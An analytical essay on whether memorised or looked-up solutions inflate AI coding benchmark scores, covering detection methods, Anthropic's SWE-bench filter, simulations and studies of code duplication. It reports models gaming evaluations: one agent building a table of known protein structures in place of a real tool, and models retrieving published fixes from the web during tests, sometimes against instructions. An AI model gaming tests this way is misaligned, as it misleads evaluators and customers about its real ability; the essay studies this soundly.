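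The execution test took two minutes per function in Python and five in Rust, so Meeus and colleagues also checked whether quicker measures gave the same answers. They set each measure to wrongly flag 1% of the functions that didn't behave like the original. Text measures then caught 26% to 29% of the functions that did. The best model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught 68%, far more than structural measures, but only 37% with different instructions.

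In this test, 1.97% of the functions behaved like the original. Because real matches were so rare, 42% of even the best judge's flags would be false. Out of 10,000 functions, it would correctly flag about 134 of the 197 real matches and wrongly flag 98 others.

That is the error rate for recognising equivalent behaviour, which is easier than telling whether the model remembered the code. A judge that sees only two finished programs has no reference model to show what the model would have written without prior exposure to the code.

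### Long overlaps in whole projects

Long passages of identical code are much stronger evidence of recall than similar short functions. Ding and colleagues switched off internet access when they had 13 models build whole projects from specifications, so the models couldn't look up the original code online.

The other models in the study are a rough reference group. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol built 61.2% of the projects successfully, yet no more than 14.35% of its code for any project overlapped with the original. For Opus 4.6, an older Claude model, the overlap never exceeded 33.34%. Models can evidently meet many of these specifications without writing much of the same code. Claude Fable 5 had an overlap of more than 75% on 13 projects, and memory is by far the most likely explanation.

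It is harder to tell how much this recall raised the scores. Fable 5 passed its heavily overlapping projects about as often as the rest, while Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 did five to ten points better on theirs. But the heavily overlapping projects may have been harder than the others. Suppose Fable 5 passed 65% of both groups, while models with little overlap passed 60% of the other projects but only 40% of the ones where Fable 5 overlapped heavily. Fable 5 would then have a large advantage from recall that comparing its own pass rates wouldn't reveal. Ding and colleagues don't report how the other models did on those projects.

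### Looking at the work as well as the result

In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) also examined how models arrived at their code. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asked four coding agents to rebuild parts of three AI tools used in biology. The agents had no internet access, but received training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the tool's full paper or only its abstract.

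A Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge read the transcripts of all 72 attempts and looked for technical details that weren't in the supplied material. It found clear signs of recall in 7 attempts and suggestive signs in 17. Of the 24 flagged attempts, 17 involved rebuilding ProteinMPNN, a widely copied protein-design tool from 2022. Another three involved a tool whose code has never been public, so the judge must have been mistaken or detected recall of something other than the code, such as the published paper.

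The judge also flagged more attempts when the agents had the full paper (14 of 36) than when they had only the abstract (10 of 36). Agents with the paper had less need to remember anything, so one might expect a judge that detected only recall to flag fewer of their attempts. The judge may have mistaken some details from the paper for memories.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues also measured how much of each agent's code consisted of exact matches at least 25 tokens long. The highest average was 6.3%, for Claude Opus 5 when it rebuilt ProteinMPNN from the abstract. Those rebuilt versions scored 101.0% of the original's result on average. When it had the full paper, the overlap was at most 1.9%, but the average score rose to 109.5%. This is weak evidence, with only three attempts in each condition, but it gives no sign that copied code explains the best results.

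Comparing an agent's code with the original can also miss a serious shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match RFdiffusion3, a tool that generates protein structures, but it had only built a table of known structures. Between 86% and 98% of its structures were nearly identical to ones in a public database. Yet no agent's code for this tool overlapped with the original by more than 0.3%. The researchers found the shortcut by examining the program's output.

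They find moderate evidence of memorisation for ProteinMPNN and little for the other two tools. They don't claim to know how much memorisation contributed to the results.

### Anthropic's filter for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to show that recall didn't explain its new model's high scores on three versions of SWE-bench. It described the test in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) The new model was well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6:

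| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 |

Anthropic had tried to remove benchmark material from the training data but still found signs of memorisation in all three benchmarks. It therefore filtered the results as follows:

1. A Claude model compares each patch with the gold patch and gives it a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be memorised. It looks for signs such as distinctive comments, or identical code where other solutions exist. Its instructions are to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce.
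2. A separate rule flags patches whose comments substantially match the gold patch word for word.
3. If any model's attempt at a task is flagged, Anthropic removes that task for all the models.
4. Anthropic recalculates the pass rates and repeats the process with stricter and looser thresholds.

At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8–15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. That would leave a lead of at least 9.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 20.9 on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic reports a substantial lead at every threshold, although the results became erratic when fewer than about 30 tasks remained.

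Removing a task for every model keeps the comparison fair, because all of them are then scored on the same tasks. Anthropic also calls this conservative, meaning it works against Mythos Preview, because it removes tasks that only the older models may have memorised. But removing those tasks could equally help Mythos Preview, by taking away passes that Opus 4.6 got from memory.

The filter can also narrow Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 even when neither model has memorised anything. Patches that resemble the gold patch are more likely to pass, so the filter tends to remove tasks that at least one model solved. Mythos Preview solves more tasks, so it has more passes that the filter could remove.

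The removed tasks may have favoured Mythos Preview heavily. If the 3.5-point narrowing happened on SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview's lead on the removed tasks must have been between 33 and 53 points, depending on how many were removed. Anthropic also noticed that as it loosened the filter and put tasks back, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. It accepts that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder tasks that the older models couldn't solve.

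### A fix both worked out and remembered

On one task, Mythos Preview worked out a fix, built it and tested it. At the end, it seemed to "recall" the gold patch and submitted code with exactly the same helper functions.

A filter that compares finished patches would probably remove this task. But if the first fix would also have passed, memory added nothing to the score. Anthropic doesn't say whether the first fix would have passed.

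A filter could also make the opposite mistake and keep a task that a model passed only because of memory. GPT-5.2 remembered one parameter name, `edit_only`, that a Django task's tests required. A model could write the rest of such a patch itself and still pass only because it remembered that name. The patch might look quite unlike the original, so a filter would probably keep the task.

### Could a poor detector produce the same curve?

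Anthropic's argument depends on how well its judge recognises memorised patches. If the judge misses most of them, the lead could remain after filtering even if it came entirely from memory. The GitHub user kmdupr33 illustrated this in *anthropic-error* by simulating a case in which memory explains the whole lead.

In a simulation of 500 tasks, Opus 4.6 passes about 80%. Mythos Preview passes the same tasks and half of those Opus 4.6 failed, for a total of about 90%. These extra passes represent memorised solutions, so they account for its entire ten-point lead. Each task gets a random memorisation score between 0.05 and 0.9, and the simulation raises the scores of the extra passes by a random amount between 0.1 and 0.65, up to a maximum of 0.9. The detector is therefore useful but imperfect, because memorised solutions tend to score higher but their scores overlap with those of other tasks.

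The program then removes every task that scores above a threshold, but it does so separately for each model, whereas Anthropic removed flagged tasks for all models at once. The difference matters a great deal. These are the average leads that the simulation's assumptions imply under each method:

| Threshold | Separate filters | Shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
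| 0.7 | 9.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 9.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.3 | 9.0 points | 0.9 points |

Even with a perfect detector, separate filters would leave most of the lead in place, so the small change they produce supports the objection less than it seems to. Removing all 50 memorised passes from Mythos Preview's results would leave it with 400 passes out of 450, or 88.9%. Opus 4.6 would still have 400 out of 500, or 80%, because those 50 tasks would still count as its failures. A shared filter would remove the 50 tasks for both models, so both would score 88.9% and the lead would disappear.

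The simulation therefore doesn't reproduce Anthropic's result once it uses Anthropic's method. The objection still holds for a worse detector. If memorised patches scored no higher than other patches, filtering would remove tasks at random, and the lead would stay at about ten points at every threshold. Trying many thresholds shows whether the result depends on how strict the filter is, but not whether the judge can recognise memorised code. A judge that looks for copied code and comments might give a low score to a memorised fix that the model has reworded.

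In Anthropic's figures, the lead on SWE-bench Pro was 24.4 points, or about 178 tasks. After filtering at 0.7, a lead of at least 130 tasks remained. If memory explained the whole lead, the judge would have missed about three-quarters of it. On SWE-bench Verified, it would have missed nearly two-thirds.

Failure on that scale is possible. In the tests by Meeus and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 63% of equivalent functions with the least effective instructions. But that was at a setting that kept false alarms to 1%, whereas Anthropic chose its threshold to catch as many memorised patches as possible. Memory seems unlikely to explain the whole lead, but it could easily explain more than 3.5 points.

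Anthropic does not report testing the judge on patches for tasks that no model has seen, which would show how often it raises false alarms, or on patches from a model deliberately trained on the solutions, which would show how many recalled patches it misses.

With those two error rates, an evaluator could estimate how many passes were recalled without knowing which ones they were:

$$\text{recalled passes} = \frac{\text{flagged passes} - a \times \text{all passes}}{h - a}$$

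*h* is the share of recalled patches that the judge flags, and *a* is the share of other patches that it flags by mistake. Suppose a model passes 400 tasks and the judge flags 40 of the patches. If *h* is 68% and *a* is 1%, about 54 of the passes were recalled. If *h* is only 37% and *a* is unchanged, the number rises to 100. Subtracting all the recalled passes from the score would lower it too much, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without recalling the patch.

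### Evidence from tasks the models haven't seen

Anthropic also points out that Mythos Preview improved on internal benchmarks that weren't in any training data. This is a better kind of evidence because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a solution was recalled. But Anthropic doesn't give the results alongside this argument, so readers can't compare the gains on internal benchmarks with those on public ones.

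Large gains on private benchmarks would show that Mythos Preview had become better at programming, but some of its lead on SWE-bench could still come from memory. Anthropic first says that memorisation is "not a primary explanation" for the improvement, and later that it "does not explain" the improvement. The evidence supports the first, weaker statement much better.

Anthropic used rewritten tasks for another benchmark in the same system card, CharXiv Reasoning, which consists of questions about charts. Most of its questions and answers were in Anthropic's training data. Anthropic changed 100 of the questions or images so that the correct answers were different, and Mythos Preview did better on the new versions than on the originals. Anthropic doesn't report a similar test for SWE-bench.

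Anthropic's later system cards put less emphasis on the filter. The Claude Opus 4.8 card, from May 2026, refers readers to the April test and gives no new results in its SWE-bench section. The Claude Mythos 5 card, from June, does the same, although that model scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. The June card also says SWE-bench Pro has "reduced" public leakage of solutions, where the April card had said "no" leakage. The SWE-bench section of the Claude Opus 5 card, from July, doesn't mention the filter.

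The July card does include results on DeepSWE, whose tasks have no earlier public fix for a model to remember:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.2% | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 72.7% |

Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and by 9.8 on DeepSWE. This is good evidence that the improvement between these two models carried over to new tasks, and readers can check it without relying on a judge. The comparison doesn't include Mythos Preview, so it doesn't settle the question for that model.

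The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less favourable to Anthropic, as Fable 5 led by 15.4 points on SWE-bench Pro but trailed by 3 on DeepSWE. Recall may be part of the reason, since Fable 5 also reproduced far more public code in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. But the benchmarks differ in other ways, and many of SWE-bench Pro's tests are faulty. DeepSWE's tests may be faulty too. Anthropic says in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 that they often suit only one reference solution and rejected some code that was equally valid or more rigorous.

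## Would the same recall be available in real programming work?

Recall may explain part of Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro. A customer would still benefit from that part of the lead if the model had already seen solutions to as large a share of their tasks as of the benchmark's, because recall would then not distort the comparison. The best defence of the benchmark therefore depends on how often working programmers need code that somebody has already published.

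### How much public code is copied

Much public code is duplicated. *DéjàVu* (2017) examined 4.5 million GitHub projects, excluding forks, which are openly labelled copies of whole projects. Máj (2023), in *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*, breaks the results down by language. Exact copies made up 40% of the Java files, 71% of the Python files, 73% of the C++ files and 94% of the JavaScript files. His counts for these four languages add up to about 428 million files, of which only 85 million were distinct.

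Most of these copies didn't require anyone to write the same code twice. Máj, who worked on the original study, reports that exact copies mostly came from libraries that developers had stored inside their own projects. Only 6% of the JavaScript projects included the folder where a standard tool saves downloaded libraries, but those folders held about 70% of all the JavaScript files. Near-copies often came from tools that generate starter code, such as the files Django creates for every new project. A programmer who needs a popular library installs it, so they have no reason to ask a model to reproduce it.

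Copying looks much less common when each version of a file counts only once. *Beyond Dependencies* (2024) tracked about 16 billion file versions across nearly 108 million projects. About 80% of the projects contained copied files, but developers had copied only 6.9% of the versions. The true amount of copying is higher, because the method misses copied snippets and files that developers edited before saving them.

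Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, argues that duplicates distort a test only when they don't reflect how people will use the tool. For autocompletion, he assumes that real use involves no duplicates, since a developer who wants an existing file will copy it rather than retype it.

He also measured how much the overlap depends on where the test files come from. In one collection of 1.9 million Java files, about 24% of the test files had a near-copy in the training set when he split the files at random. When he kept each project entirely in one set, the figure was 8.9%. The second figure is the better guide for a company whose projects have never been public.

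### Small edits repeat, large ones rarely do

Programmers spend much of their time changing code, so repeated changes are better evidence than repeated files. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2013), in *A Study of Repetitiveness of Code Changes in Software Evolution*, compared changes across 2,841 Java projects, ignoring differences in local variable names and fixed values. They measured the size of a change by how many levels of code structure it covered. Replacing a single number has size 1, while rewriting an `if` statement and adding an `else` branch might have size 4.

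As many as 60–100% of the changes of sizes 1 and 2 were repeats. The share fell exponentially as the changes grew, and was very small above size 6. Across projects, bug fixes repeated about as often as other changes. The edits that programmers repeat are therefore mostly tiny, and a model that reproduces them is reusing idioms. A whole repair combines many such edits, and the combination is much less likely to have appeared before.

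Ray, Nagappan and colleagues (2015), in *The Uniqueness of Changes*, looked for longer repeats, of at least 50 tokens (about seven lines), within two Microsoft projects and the Linux kernel. They found that 75%, 83% and 87% of the changes were unique. In one of the repeats, a developer added three lines to a Linux driver for a wireless device in February 2013, and another developer added almost the same lines to the driver for a similar device in May.

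Within Linux, 94% of the changes to sound drivers repeated other changes, while 97% of those to one file-system module were unique. Two teams at the same company could therefore get very different amounts of help from solutions a model has memorised. The Microsoft figures also count repeats of code that was never public, and a model trained only on public code wouldn't have seen either copy.

Zhong and colleagues (2018) summarise two older studies of whether the parts of a bug fix already existed. In one, existing code contained everything needed to rebuild 11% of fixes. In the other, 3–17% of fixes consisted entirely of lines found in earlier code. Zhong and colleagues warn that both studies may have over- or underestimated the share. Even when all the lines exist, someone still has to choose the right ones and put them in the right place.

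### Knowing a library and knowing one fix

Most companies either adapt open-source frameworks or build their own libraries, according to *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026). A model that knows Django's history is valuable to a company that builds on Django, because it can tell a programmer which version introduced `edit_only`, why an old setting no longer works, or whether an error comes from a known bug. People pay experienced Django developers partly for this knowledge, so a benchmark shouldn't treat it as cheating.

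Remembering the patch for one particular Django bug is much less useful. A company affected by the bug would normally install a version of Django that includes the fix. The main exception is a company that can't upgrade, which may need exactly that patch applied to its old version.

A model can't remember a patch for a bug that nobody has fixed, and most bugs in private code have no published patch either. Brand and Denain point out that most software engineers work on closed-source code that models won't know. Even when a model remembers code for a similar task, the requirements may differ. Two online shops may both need a function that applies a discount, but one rounds the price of each item and the other rounds only the total. Code remembered from the first shop would sometimes charge the second shop's customers the wrong amount.

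*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) allows a comparison of the two kinds of knowledge, because some of its newer tasks come from projects in the original SWE-bench. The best combination of model and agent software solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified but 19.25% of the new benchmark. It solved 22.96% of the 216 new tasks from the original projects and 18.89% of the 1,103 tasks from other projects.

Familiarity with the projects therefore seems to add about four points, which is small enough to be chance. The true effect may be larger, since the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. The remaining gap of about 20 points is between old and new tasks from largely the same projects, so knowing the library can't easily explain it. Memory of the old fixes might explain it, but the Verified tasks were also easier because people had screened them for clear descriptions.

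### Scores on private tasks

Scale AI bought code from 18 startups to make the 276 private tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Every model on its leaderboard did worse on these than on the public tasks. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, gives figures for two models from 2025, and Scale AI's 2026 leaderboard adds the model that did best on the private tasks:

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Drop (points) |
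|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |

The original paper seems to show a far larger drop for GPT-5, from 41.8% to 15.7%. But the paper probably used different settings for its two tables, because the leaderboard lists GPT-5 at only 23.1% on the same public tasks.

Even the smaller drops needn't come from recall. The startups' code may be harder to work with, and the models may know the public projects well without remembering any fixes. Muse Spark's private score, based on 276 tasks, also has a margin of error of plus or minus 5.5 points. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends matched controls and private "mirrors" (unpublished tasks built to resemble the public ones). She finds that nobody has yet established a comparable gap for work on whole repositories.

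*From Observation to Explanation* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote 400 Python classes (bundles of related functions) from real projects, some older than the models' training cutoffs and some newer. The difference in performance between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. The paper concludes that this rules out memorisation as an explanation, but that is too strong, because a test of this size could easily miss a difference of several points. The result is still a reason not to assume that models always do much better on code they could have seen.

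Private work also differs from benchmarks in ways that have nothing to do with memory. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor and its own coding models, builds an internal benchmark from real sessions with its coding agents. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that scores on public benchmarks often correlate only loosely with usefulness. The median task description in Cursor's benchmark is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks it examined. A model may do worse on such tasks because it has trouble working out what the user wants, even if it never relied on recall.

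### Looking up the answer during the test

A model with internet access can sometimes find a published fix during a test. CAISI, the centre for AI standards at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this solution contamination, which it defined in 2025 as an agent solving a task with information that goes beyond what the evaluators intended and what would be available in the setting they are trying to imitate. A programmer repairing a new bug can't read next year's version of the code, so a model tested on that skill shouldn't be able to read it either.

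CAISI searched its own records and found that successful lookups were rare. On SWE-bench Verified, only OpenAI's o3 had used a newer version of the code to solve tasks, and it did so on two of 498. The search tool may have missed some cases.

Newer models look up far more solutions. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a 2026 audit by Cursor in which an AI agent read the records of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful solutions were retrieved, mostly from the web. When Cursor restricted access to the internet and to the projects' later history, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

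Much of the retrieval was unnecessary. Opus 4.8 originally passed about 637 tasks and retrieved solutions for about 400 of them (63%), but it passed only about 103 fewer tasks under the restrictions. If the restrictions affected only the tasks with retrieved solutions, the model could solve about three-quarters of those without looking anything up. Counting all 400 as false passes would greatly understate its ability. The 73.0% may also include fixes the model remembered from training, since the restrictions didn't affect its memory.

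Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, because its models compete with Anthropic's and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own. But Cursor published a bigger drop in score for its own model than for Anthropic's. The 63% figure depends on an AI auditor whose error rate Jain doesn't report, so the fall in scores is the stronger evidence. Jain also notes that the size of the effect depends on the instructions, and that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more retrieval attempts.

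### Does recall deserve the same verdict as lookup?

CAISI distinguishes looking up a fix online from contamination of the training data, but its reason for objecting to lookup also applies to recall. If nobody has fixed a bug, a model can't find the fix online or remember it from training. When a benchmark score is meant to show how well a model repairs such bugs, a pass that depended on a published fix is equally weak evidence whether the model looked up the fix or remembered it.

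The best reason for treating recall differently from internet access is that memory is part of the model. Evaluators and customers can both switch off internet access, but what the model has learned is available in every job. If an evaluator could erase everything a model remembers about Django, they would be testing a different model from the one the customer will use.

The model will bring what it has memorised to every job. This is a convincing reason to count knowledge of Django, which will help with future tasks, but a poor reason to count memory of a particular fix, which hardly any job will need.

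Lookup can also be acceptable. When a library has a known bug, a good programmer searches for an existing fix before writing a new one. Jain accepts that broad access may be part of the task in some tests. For a company that mostly wants to apply published fixes to old software, a fair test would allow both lookup and recall, because both would be available in the work.

Lookup and recall also call for different remedies. Lookup leaves a record, and an evaluator can block it and rerun the same tasks, as Cursor did. An evaluator can't block a model's memory in the same way, so excluding recall usually requires new tasks. A model that searches after being told not to has also disobeyed an instruction, which is a reason to trust it less, whereas remembering a solution breaks no rule.

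### Measuring the exposure share in use

None of these studies measured the exposure share in real work. They counted files, edits or lines, and a task may involve many of each. Only 8.9% of Java files had near-copies in other projects, and 75–87% of longer changes were unique even within one project, so the share is probably well below a quarter for tasks as large as a typical SWE-bench repair. That is a rough guess and may be far too low for routine work such as setting up a new website.

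If a model had seen every gold patch in SWE-bench but only a quarter of the solutions to a company's tasks, three-quarters of the advantage it gained from recall would still be error in the benchmark score. The defender's reply would therefore only reduce the problem.

A company could measure its own exposure share by randomly sampling the tasks its programmers give to a coding assistant and searching public code from before the model's training cutoff for a solution to each. If it found solutions to 24 of 300 tasks, the share would be 8%, give or take about three percentage points. Cursor's benchmark shows that collecting tasks from real sessions is practical, although the company would need its programmers' permission and a way to keep private code confidential.

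The answer would depend a lot on what counts as a solution, just as the figures for MBPP did. A company should therefore report a strict figure for near-copies and a looser one for programs that do the same job with different code. It should apply the same definitions to the benchmark so that it can compare the two shares. Public code is only a stand-in for the training data, which the model's developer could search directly.

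Comparing the model's pass rates on tasks with and without a match would then give a rough estimate of the recall advantage in real work. With only 24 matches, the estimate would be very uncertain, and the matched tasks might also be easier. A company that only wants to choose between models can instead test them on bugs it has recently fixed in its own private code, as long as it hasn't sent the fixes to the models' developers.
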